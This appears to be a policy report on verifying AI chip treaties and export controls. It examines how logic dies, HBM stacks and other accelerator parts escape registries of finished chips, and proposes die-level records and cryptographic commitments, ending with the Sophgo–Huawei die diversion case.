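# Accounting for AI accelerator parts: dies, memory and boards outside a registry of finished chips

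## How an AI accelerator is built and what a registry of finished units records

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and its successors; Google and Amazon design others for their own data centres. Many proposals for governing AI begin by counting accelerators, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. These proposals usually rely on a registry, which lists each finished accelerator under a unique identifier and records every change of owner until the device is destroyed.

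An accelerator is assembled from parts made by different companies in several countries. The parts exist for weeks or months before they become a finished unit, and some outlast it. Even if the registry has an entry for every finished accelerator, whether someone can still build an unregistered one from parts depends on how the parts are put together and when each unit's record begins.

### From wafer to server

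The company whose name is on an accelerator generally does not manufacture it. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. It contracts out the manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC starts with a blank wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer over several months. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Scher and colleagues say TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and think it likely that only two or three plants support the five-nanometre process used for most of them. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, in which SMIC manufactures chips for Huawei.

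The processed wafer carries a grid of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that will do the accelerator's computing. An H100's die is about the size of a large postage stamp, and about sixty fit on a wafer. At wafer test, a tester checks each die's circuits through fine needles pressed onto its contacts and sorts working dies from failures. A unique code, the die identifier, is usually burned into one-time fuses on the die at this stage too. A saw then cuts the wafer, and machines pick out the good dies. TSMC does some of this work, but contractors such as ASE and King Yuan Electronics, also in Taiwan, do much of the industry's testing. A die can therefore leave the plant that made it while still part of an uncut wafer.

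The memory is made separately. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron, make wafers of memory dies, thin them, run vertical connections through them and stack eight, twelve or more dies into a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack, which the memory maker tests and sells as one part. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists no other producers. Most stacks cross at least one border on their way to the packaging plant. They usually change owner too, because the accelerator's designer typically buys them and has them sent on.

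Packaging brings memory and logic together. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines set logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, and then mount the interposer on a substrate that connects it to the outside. An H100 has one logic die and five working HBM stacks, while Nvidia's later B200 has two logic dies and eight stacks, so converting a count of dies into a count of accelerators requires a parts list. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described the plants that cut and package wafers as less concentrated than the plants that make them. That is still fair for cutting and testing, but not for the interposer step, where Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield.

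In final test, the package runs under power and heat. Units that pass are packaged accelerators, which are what most registry proposals mean by finished units. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron put one or more accelerators on a board and build the boards into servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell the servers. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an accelerator may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling.

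Along this route, the company that owns a part often does not have possession of it. A designer may own dies that are on a contractor's shelf, and those dies may move to another contractor without being sold. A registry that records movements only from sales reports would miss such a transfer. Some companies used to track chips by having employees watch the production run at the plant, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to scale to millions of chips.

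### What a registry is for

Under an international agreement that limits AI development, each party wants to know that the others have no large hidden stock of accelerators. One of the verification goals that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is that no actor should have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of AI chips, that it could use for violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for pursuing that goal by tracking chips more than by searching for buildings, because covert data centres may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training will allow many sites to work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. They propose locating the chips at some starting point, for example by monitoring fabrication plants, and keeping them under watch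 from then on, a method that can be no more accurate than the starting count.

Export-control enforcement has the narrower aim of finding out whether a unit is where its buyer said it would be. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of them reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The controls depend on someone being able to check who holds a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

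A registry with random inspections is one remedy. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, list exported chips with their owners and require a report whenever an owner resells, destroys or loses one. Every two weeks the agency would draw identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose that N of S registered chips are no longer with their owners. One draw misses them with probability 1 − N/S, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. For a confidence p of catching at least one, the agency needs

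n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

inspections. With a million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and 90 percent confidence, n comes to 229, or about 460 a year if the assurance is to hold for every six-month period.

That is a small number of inspections for a large stock, which is the scheme's main attraction. But the formula applies only to chips that somebody registered and then diverted. An accelerator built outside the registry has no identifier to draw, so it has no chance of being selected, however many inspections the agency pays for.

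The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress was still negotiating in mid-November 2026, has a similar limit. The bill would track the location of exported chips through facility inspections, company attestations or signals that the chips exchange with servers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) places the audits and inventories at the buyer's approved destination, so they would happen after export. Signals also give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* mentions. A loose die or memory stack cannot return a signal because it has no board or power supply.

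### The register in the Scher draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 shows fairly precisely what a registry under a treaty might contain. It aims to halt the development of superintelligent AI, under a coalition led by the United States and China, and it registers hardware by the cluster. Each party must declare every set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, whose computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. (One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.) Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed this threshold. The drafters chose it because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of the size the treaty prohibits.

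Each party submits a register of its clusters to a technical body within 120 days after the treaty takes effect. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and "serial or other unique identifiers where available". The party must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

Two provisions weaken this register as a check on parts. Serial numbers are recorded only "where available", so an entry can be just a quantity, which does not change when someone swaps one unit for another. This exception may be small in practice, since most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers, as *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* observes. The cluster threshold matters more. Sets below 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside declared facilities, and for these the draft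 calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters. The drafters decided against registering every chip and every sale, partly because they expect few loose units to remain once all clusters are registered. That expectation does not account for new units made from stray parts. Even at a mediocre yield, a single wafer of H100 dies holds more good dies than it takes to cross the threshold.

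The draft deals with production in a separate article. Monitoring starts with fabrication and extends to logic dies, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly, and any plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The article is clearly meant to cover parts, but it leaves the list of activities and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. Anyone designing an accounting system from this text still has to decide what a monitor at the foundry should record, and how to reconcile those records with the register of clusters months later.

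### Where other proposals start the record

The CNAS registry starts latest, at export. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a US registration requirement, would start at manufacture but make the vendors responsible for registration. It argues that the government would need the cooperation of only two or three American companies, since Nvidia and AMD held over 95 percent of the market. This would make the registry easy to administer, but the companies responsible for the record would not be the ones that hold the wafers.

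*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, after which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would have the same parties report on chips "from fabrication to data centre to destruction". Neither paper specifies whether a "chip" is the die or the package, which is finished weeks later. On the risk of untraced "ghost chips", Sastry and colleagues argue that it would be very difficult to build a secret plant that could make anything near the state of the art. That argument is convincing, but it does not address dies that are made in a known plant and disappear afterwards.

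Other proposals explicitly cover earlier stages of the supply chain. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that foundries, chip manufacturers and their suppliers report production volumes and sales, which inspectors would compare with factory logs, customs papers and large users' purchases. This accounting by quantity could reveal a shortfall without identifying the missing items. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a nuclear-style arrangement in which leading-edge plants would regularly account for the AI chips they make, with continuous monitoring of what enters and leaves.

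Shavit's proposal comes closest to joining the two kinds of record. A chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each item, would cover wafers and later dies, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The chip's identifier would enter a directory of chip owners only when the chip reached its final owner, at the end of that chain.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight recent proposals and found production tracking in six, a registry of chip locations in seven, and both in five. Their comparison records whether a proposal contains a measure, but not how detailed its counts would be. US export law already applies to stages before the finished unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends the presumptions that chip fabricators and packagers face when they export advanced logic chips, and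 leaves designers in countries subject to licensing fewer ways to overcome them. These rules govern who may receive a chip but do not provide a running count. How early a registry should begin depends on cost and confidentiality as well as coverage.

### Where parts exist without an entry

For a registry that makes its first entry when an accelerator passes final test, the production line looks like this:

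| Point on the line | What exists there | Entry in a unit-level registry |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and wafer test | Wafers, good logic dies, failed dies | None |
| Memory plant | HBM stacks | None |
| Packaging plant | Interposers, dies and stacks in stock, partly assembled packages | None |
| Final test | Packaged accelerators, rejects, engineering samples | For units that pass; the rest depend on the rules |
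| Server plant and data centre | Boards and servers with accelerators in them | Yes, if owners report transfers |
| Repair and scrap | Dismantled units, boards, recovered parts | For the original unit, none for its parts |

The longest gap in the registry's coverage comes before packaging. If a tray of tested dies disappeared between the test contractor and the packaging plant, every registry entry would still be correct, because none refers to those dies. To build accelerators from them, whoever has the tray would also need HBM stacks, interposers and a plant able to join them, which rules out most thieves but not a state with a packaging industry.

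Samples and rejects leave the production line outside the normal sales route. An engineering sample is a working unit made before regular production, which the designer lends or gives to partners for testing, often before there is a product to register. A reject has failed a test, but the fault may be in its speed or in one section of the die, and the rest may work perfectly well. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus AI chips as functional until the technical body certifies their destruction, and bars unauthorised salvage.

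The last gap arises when someone takes a registered unit apart. A repair shop may move a working package from a damaged board to a sound one, or a recycler may recover memory from a unit whose owner has reported it destroyed. What the registry still tracks depends on which part carried the identifier. If the identifier was the board's serial number, the entry stays with the board, and the accelerator remains in use without an entry.

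## Choosing which parts to count

An accelerator's board carries hundreds of components, mostly capacitors, connectors and voltage regulators that any electronics distributor sells. An inspector would learn almost nothing from records of all of them. Component-level accounting means keeping records of parts before they become a finished accelerator and after they leave one. It is practical only for a short list of parts, which the registry's designer has to choose.

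Five tests help decide which parts to count. First, the accelerator must need the part to work. A part that fails this test is a poor candidate however well it does on the other four, which are matters of degree. Substitutes for the part should be scarce. Few companies should make it, because an inspector has to check records at every maker. An inspector must be able to identify the part, or at least count it. Finally, it should have few innocent uses, since otherwise most of the records will concern phones and laptops.

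### Logic dies and memory stacks

An accelerator can't compute without its logic die, and a die from another design can't replace it, because the interposer's wiring and the software fit only one design. TSMC makes most of these dies, and each one usually has its own identifier. Wafers have more innocent uses than finished accelerator dies do. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's model of the supply of AI chip components, estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025. Apple alone probably used more three-nanometre wafers than those four companies combined. An inspector who counted every advanced wafer would therefore mostly be counting processors for consumer devices. But once TSMC has printed an accelerator's circuits on a wafer, its dies have few other uses, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to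 tell AI chips from phone chips easily.

HBM stacks are nearly as good a choice. Three companies account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers bought about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025. Chinese AI companies account for part of the rest. An engineer who is still designing a chip can choose another kind of memory, but once the die is fabricated, its memory controllers work only with the kind they were designed for. A stray die designed for HBM is therefore useless without it. Inspectors can count stacks easily, but whether they can tell one stack from another depends on the memory makers' records.

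### Interposers, substrates, boards and interconnect

Every package that TSMC assembles with its CoWoS process needs an interposer. According to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, TSMC had about 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in late 2024, while the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu had a similar process of uncertain quality. The ability to join the parts is scarcer than the interposers. A basic silicon interposer has no computing circuits, so an older chip plant can make one, and anyone with a packaging line good enough to use a stolen interposer can probably get interposers some other way. Counting interposers is still useful for checking the packaging plant, which should use one for every package it assembles.

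Accelerators also need substrates and boards, but many companies make these for all sorts of electronics. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production and puts substrates, boards and final assembly in an "auxiliary" category. Its model estimates that these auxiliary parts cost roughly $250 to $800 per accelerator, depending on the design. At that price, a missing board would not stop anyone who has the dies and the memory. Boards still deserve an entry because the serial number in the registry may be the board's.

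Interconnect parts are the switch chips, network cards, optical modules and cables that join accelerators into a cluster. A single accelerator can run without them, but a large training run needs them. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links than running a finished model, so slow cables would effectively rule it out. Only Nvidia makes the switches for NVLink, its fast connection between accelerators, and those switches have few other uses. But a builder can use ordinary data-centre networking instead, with some loss of speed, and there is far too much of that equipment to account for.

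| Rank | Part | Reasons to count it | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logic die | Every design has one; usually has its own identifier; no use outside its design | Most advanced wafers carry other products |
| 2 | HBM stack | Three main makers; in short supply; few other buyers | Some accelerators do without it |
| 3 | Interposer | One per package; a check on the packaging plant | Older plants can make it |
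| 4 | Board | May carry the registered serial number | Cheap, with many makers |
| 5 | Interconnect parts | Large training runs need them | Ordinary network equipment can replace them |
| 6 | Substrate | Every package needs one | Many other processors use the same kind |

Scher and colleagues set much the same priorities in the notes to their draft treaty, putting HBM production and logic-die fabrication first. Whether the die or the HBM stack should come first is debatable. HBM was scarcer in late 2025, but the die is the only part on the list that every accelerator needs and no other product uses.

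### From missing parts to possible accelerators

A loss of parts matters because of what someone could build with them, and the part that runs out first sets the limit. Suppose that D logic dies, S stacks and I interposers are missing, and that one accelerator takes d dies, s stacks and i interposers. The number of working accelerators that someone could assemble is at most

U = Y × min(D/d, S/s, I/i, …)

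where "min" picks the smallest of the ratios and Y is the assembly yield, the share of assembled packages that work. The dots stand for any other part that the builder cannot easily buy. Yield multiplies the whole result because a package that fails usually takes its dies and its memory with it.

The rest of the report uses a hypothetical accelerator with two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one interposer. Suppose that 10,000 dies and 24,000 stacks go missing, and that whoever builds with them has enough interposers. The dies would be enough for 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 units and the stacks for 24,000 ÷ 8 = 3,000. Memory therefore limits the builder to 3,000 units before yield losses, with 4,000 dies left over. At a yield of 90 percent, 2,700 units would work.

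AI Frontiers uses the same arithmetic to forecast China's production. It projects that Chinese memory makers will produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each at a 70 percent yield. The calculation gives that result (612,500) only if "dies" means whole stacks. If it meant single memory dies, with eight in each stack, the result would be under 80,000. A registry that receives reports from several memory makers would first have to define its unit of count. The same commentary estimates that 13 million stockpiled stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which is 13 million divided by eight with no allowance for failures. At a 70 percent yield, the total would be about 1.1 million.

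The formula also uses a fixed parts list, so it may underestimate how many units could be built. Some designs can run with less memory than they have room for. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with only five of its six memory positions in use. If the hypothetical accelerator could run on six stacks, the missing 24,000 stacks would be enough for 4,000 units, each with a quarter less memory. For a worst-case estimate, the verifier should divide by the smallest number of parts a unit needs to work.

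### While the scarcest part stays scarce

In the running example, if another 10,000 dies went missing, no more accelerators could be built, because there would be no memory to go with them. Another 8,000 missing HBM stacks would allow 1,000 more. Good records of HBM could therefore cap the number of unregistered accelerators even if the records of dies were poor. This would suit a verifier with few inspectors, since three companies make nearly all of the stacks. Once 40,000 stacks are missing, the original 10,000 dies become the limit.

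The scarcest part can change within a year. According to Epoch AI, the four big designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded capacity, and their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of the HBM supply rose from about two thirds throughout 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025, largely because Nvidia's newer accelerators carry much more memory. A verification system designed in late 2024 to track packaging as the bottleneck would therefore have been tracking the wrong part a year later. Epoch AI's figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and the quarterly ones are less certain than the annual ones, but the change is large enough that it would still appear if the estimates were off by a good deal.

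The world market is also only a rough guide to what a particular builder lacks. Huawei, for instance, had a large stock of logic dies, so its limit was memory. Another country might have a memory industry but no source of dies. The formula's ratios have to describe the parts the suspected builder could have, and a verifier will often know only some of them.

Parts can also be stored and used later. The 4,000 dies left over in the example are harmless until someone finds memory for them, but 16,000 more memory stacks would turn them into another 2,000 accelerators. The die records would not change on the day those stacks disappeared, so a verifier who had dismissed the earlier die shortfall because memory was scarce would underestimate the danger. Verifiers should keep a running total of the shortfall in each part over the years, and subtract missing parts only when someone finds them or proves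 that they were destroyed.

### Parts per accelerator in 2025 and 2026

The hypothetical accelerator is close to what Nvidia sells. In 2025 Nvidia described Blackwell Ultra, the design behind its B300, as two logic dies that work as one processor, with eight stacks of memory. In 2026 it described the successor, Rubin, as having two computing dies and up to 288 gigabytes of the newer HBM4 memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts eight memory stacks on Rubin.

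| Accelerator | Logic dies that compute | HBM stacks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022, for comparison) | 1 | 5 | 80 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2 | 8 | 288 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 8 | 288 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 8 small | 8 | 288 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 8 | 128 GB |

Even simple figures like these are easy to get wrong. A correction note on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra page refers to "the proper 12 HBM stacks instead of 8", although the specification above it lists eight stacks of twelve memory dies each. Eight is correct because the memory connection is 8,192 bits wide and each stack of this generation provides 1,024 bits. An inspector who used twelve would underestimate by a third how many accelerators a batch of stacks could supply.

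The formula needs a separate "dies per unit" ratio for each kind of die, because a single column headed "dies" would mix parts that cannot replace each other. Rubin has separate small dies for its external connections, and the eight computing dies in AMD's MI355X sit on two larger ones that hold the connections and memory controllers.

The parts list can also change after a product is named. Nvidia had planned Rubin Ultra with four computing dies and sixteen memory stacks. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia dropped that version for one with two dies because the larger package was too hard to manufacture. A registry should therefore attach the parts list to a product revision and a date.

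### Accelerators without HBM

Some accelerators use no HBM. According to the online reference AgentWiki, Rubin CPX, a variant that Nvidia announced for reading long prompts, has one computing die and 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards. Intel designed its Crescent Island accelerator around LPDDR5X, which is common in phones and laptops. Groq and Cerebras put their chips' main working memory on the logic silicon.

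For designs that don't use HBM, the formula has no HBM term. With a one-die accelerator like Rubin CPX, 10,000 missing dies could become 10,000 units before yield losses. The builder could buy the memory on the open market, and HBM records would not limit the number of units. Counting GDDR7 or LPDDR5X instead would be impractical because so many ordinary products use them, so the accounts would have to be based on the logic dies.

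How much accelerators without HBM weaken the case for tracking it depends on how useful they are. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin CPX at 20 petaFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) of dense 4-bit arithmetic from one die, against 33.3 from the two-die Rubin, so CPX does more per die. Nvidia probably achieved this by leaving out circuits for higher-precision arithmetic, which matter more in training. Slower memory also leaves a processor idle while it waits for data, especially when a model is generating text. HBM is still the better choice for most large-scale work, which is why nearly all leading accelerators have it. But a verifier should know which design each missing die belongs to, because a die for an HBM-free design needs one fewer scarce part to become a working accelerator.

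### How large a loss matters

To compare a loss of parts with the limits in published proposals, one has to convert accelerators into H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the H100 at 2 petaFLOPS of dense 8-bit arithmetic and Blackwell Ultra at 5. If the hypothetical accelerator performs like Blackwell Ultra, each unit counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the 3,000 units in the example count as 7,500.

That is almost 470 times the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With that much computing power, a prohibited training run that would take 16 H100s two years would take about a day and a half. Seven units, or 14 dies and 56 stacks, are enough to cross the limit. The treaty also limits total memory to 1,280 gigabytes. If each unit has 288 gigabytes, as Blackwell Ultra does, five units exceed that, so even 10 dies and 40 stacks would be too many to lose. Plants handle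 parts by the million, and accounts that record only quantities are unlikely ever to be that exact. A verifier who wants assurance at this level needs an identifier for every die, and ideally for every stack.

The other scale is the size at which satellites can find a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. This is mostly because a 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd beside such a small building. A 1-megawatt site's cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data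 centre above that size and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts.

At 7,500 H100-equivalents, the example falls below this line. It would draw about 6 megawatts, assuming that power for cooling and the rest of the servers grows in proportion to the chips' own ratings. Clymer's sample has no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it does not show whether a classifier would find one this size. The line rises as chips do more computing per watt, because satellites detect heat and buildings rather than computing performance. Blackwell Ultra's maximum power is twice that of the H100 for 2.5 times the 8-bit performance, so a 10-megawatt site could now hold about 12,500 H100-equivalents. Based on SemiAnalysis's comparison with the previous generation, one Rubin is worth about 4 H100s at 16-bit precision and almost 9 at 8-bit. The same 24,000 stacks would therefore yield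 12,000 or 26,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the precision used, and if a treaty does not specify it, the parties could disagree about whether a loss is serious.

For the hypothetical accelerator, 10,000 H100-equivalents means 4,000 units, or 8,000 dies and 32,000 memory stacks. A wafer holds about sixty H100 dies, and the dies in newer accelerators are of similar size. If between 50 and 85 percent of them work, the range Epoch AI gives for advanced processes, 8,000 working dies would take roughly 160 to 270 wafers. TSMC shipped an estimated 576,000 wafers of its five-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025, so the loss would be less than 0.05 percent of that quarter's output. Industry-wide production statistics would never show a loss that small, so the records would have to follow individual batches through individual plants.

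At the start of an agreement, finding the finished chips that nobody can place would matter far more than preventing a few thousand accelerators from being built from stray parts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI in which 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced so far are traceable to an owner, and they think that on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. But their analysis treats this search as a one-time task at entry and assumes that no new chips reach unmonitored hands afterwards. Steady losses of parts would break that assumption. A country that lost 800 dies and 3,200 stacks a year to the same hidden builder would reach the 10,000 mark in ten years, though no single year's loss would look alarming. Losses should therefore be totalled from the start of the agreement and compared with 8,000 dies and 32,000 stacks.

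## Recording logic dies from the wafer onward

To keep a running total of missing dies, a verifier has to know how many dies the foundry made and be able to tell them apart. Most of this data already exists, because foundries and test contractors track individual dies, mainly to find out why some fail. A registry could use the same files.

### How a die gets its identity

Foundries process wafers in lots, usually of 25, and mark each wafer with a code near its edge. Every die sits at a fixed row and column on its wafer. The lot, wafer, row and column together identify one die among all those the foundry has made, even before the die carries a number of its own.

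At wafer test, the tester records each position as a pass, a failure, or a grade in between for a die that works only at lower speed. The file of results, called the wafer map, guides the machines that later pick dies off the sawn wafer. A lot of 25 wafers with 60 dies each has 1,500 positions, so if 70 percent of the dies pass, the maps will show 1,050 good dies and 450 failures. The two counts must add up to 1,500 whatever the yield, so an inspector can check the total without knowing anything about the design. It is much harder to check whether a die recorded as a failure really failed.

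The fuses typically store this address in coded form as the die's identifier. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, an essay proposing a way to protect these records, describes the common version, the ECID (electronic chip ID) of the IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard. Nobody can restore a blown fuse. Someone with electrical access could blow more fuses and spoil the code, but could not change it to a code of their choice without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit. Forging or copying identifiers is therefore possible, but expensive to do in quantity.

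Once a die is on a board, an inspector can easily read its code by connecting a standard adapter to the four or five pins of the board's test port, without opening the package. A loose die has no board, so reading its code takes the same kind of fine needles that the wafer tester uses, and nobody at a loading dock can simply scan a tray of bare dies. Between wafer test and final test, handlers have to rely on the map, each die's position in the tray and the seal on the box.

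Cankaya infers that TSMC has a complete archive of such codes but cites no document that confirms it. The inference is reasonable, since a foundry could hardly trace its defects without a similar record. But the IEEE standard does not require designers to include an ECID, and TSMC doesn't test every wafer itself. When ASE or King Yuan runs the wafer test, that contractor records the codes first, so a registry that asked only TSMC might receive wafer numbers without the codes.

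### What a registry would take from the foundry

A usable record of a lot needs more than a list of codes:

| Entry | Who has it | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lot and wafer numbers | Foundry | Check the count against wafers started |
| Design and revision | Foundry, designer | Find out which accelerator the dies fit |
| Customer and delivery address | Foundry | Know whom to ask about missing dies |
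| Wafer map | Whoever runs the wafer test | Count good and failed dies |
| Die identifiers | Whoever runs the wafer test | Match dies with finished accelerators |
| Signed receipt | Sender and receiver | Establish who last held the dies |

The registry should open an entry for each wafer when the foundry finishes it, and add the die identifiers after the test. If the registry waited for the identifiers, a wafer that disappeared on the way to the test contractor would leave no record of its roughly sixty dies.

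Custody should pass to the packager when the packager has counted the delivery and signed for it. The invoice doesn't show when this happens, because the designer often owns the dies throughout. If an outside contractor does the packaging, both companies can sign for the lot, the wafers and the number of good dies on the maps. If TSMC packages the dies itself, they only move between TSMC buildings and no outsider signs for them, so inspectors would need to insist on an internal receipt. Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company that handles a chip adds a digital signature to its ECID at every handover, so two companies would have to cooperate to fake one.

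The packager's count can't be fully confirmed until final test, when the tester powers the package and can read the codes inside it. The packager would then report which dies went into which accelerator, and the registry can close the die entries and open one for the finished unit. A die entry that stays open much longer than packaging normally takes would be a reason to visit whoever last signed for the die.

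### Protecting the records from later changes

All of this depends on private companies' files, which an employee could change. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its two-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. Cankaya argues that insiders who can do this could also edit a production database to hide diverted chips, and that ordinary backups and access logs would not stop someone with database access and state backing.

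Cankaya's remedy is for TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its die records while keeping the records themselves secret. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, a text with one character changed gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same result. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one:

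1. TSMC writes an entry for each die and calculates its hash.
2. It puts the hashes in pairs, joins the two in each pair, and hashes the result.
3. It repeats this with the new hashes, which are half as many each time, until one is left. This last hash is the root.
4. It publishes the root with the date.

For four dies A, B, C and D, with H for the hash function, the calculation is

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

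If somebody edits entry C a year later, H(C) changes, which changes the hash of the pair C and D and, in turn, the root. Anyone who kept the published root can see that it no longer matches the archive.

TSMC could also prove that die C was in the archive without revealing the rest. It would give an inspector the entry for C, the hash H(D) and the combined hash of A and B, and the inspector would recalculate the root from these. The proof stays short as the archive grows, because each added layer doubles the number of dies the tree can hold, so twenty hashes are enough for a million dies. Cankaya would have TSMC publish a new root with every batch and leave out the batch's size, so that competitors learn nothing about volumes. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, has used this technique for more than 2.5 billion entries since 2013.

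Die addresses are predictable, so a person who received H(D) as part of a proof could hash every plausible address until one matched, and would then know that die D exists. A long random number in each entry prevents this guessing.

The published root shows that nobody has altered the archive since the publication date. Cankaya therefore wants TSMC to start soon, since a root published before a dispute is more credible than one published during it. The essay also suggests that both the United States and China could use the record, because neither would have to trust a company under the other's control. That seems optimistic, since TSMC has to comply with US export law and Chinese officials may not accept it as neutral. Its archive also doesn't include the dies that SMIC makes for Huawei.

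The root doesn't show where a die went, which Cankaya acknowledges is the harder problem. It also isn't evidence that the archive was complete, because the calculation would work just as well if TSMC had left out a wafer lot. Cankaya finds this possibility contrived, since someone would have had to make chips secretly, and put pressure on TSMC, before governments had much interest in off-the-books production. That is a good answer for chips from past years, but a weaker one for chips made once a treaty is in prospect, because a government that expects limits has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

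The addresses can help reveal missing entries. If the archive has entries for only 58 of a wafer's 60 positions, or for 24 of a lot's 25 wafers, an inspector can ask about the gap. A missing lot may leave no gap, so somebody still has to count the wafers that go through the plant. If an inspector reads a TSMC code from an accelerator and TSMC can't produce an entry for it, the archive was incomplete. To make that check conclusive, TSMC should sort the entries by identifier before it builds the tree. It could then prove that a code is absent by showing the two entries on either side of where it would be.

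Cankaya says the commitment would cost practically nothing, which is true of the hashing. Collecting the codes from test contractors and agreeing on what an entry contains would take more work. If an entry contains only the die's identifier, the root fixes the list of dies. If TSMC adds the design, the customer and the delivery address, the root also fixes TSMC's account of each sale, so the company could not revise it later. That account could still be false, for example if the customer lied to TSMC.

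### TSMC's dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B

That happened in what is probably the largest known diversion of AI logic dies. Nobody stole anything from a plant, and the foundry was not missing any dies.

US trade restrictions have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC used its seven-nanometre class of processes to make a large number of dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining machines. According to a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The letter cites a SemiAnalysis figure of roughly $500 million for the value of the wafers.

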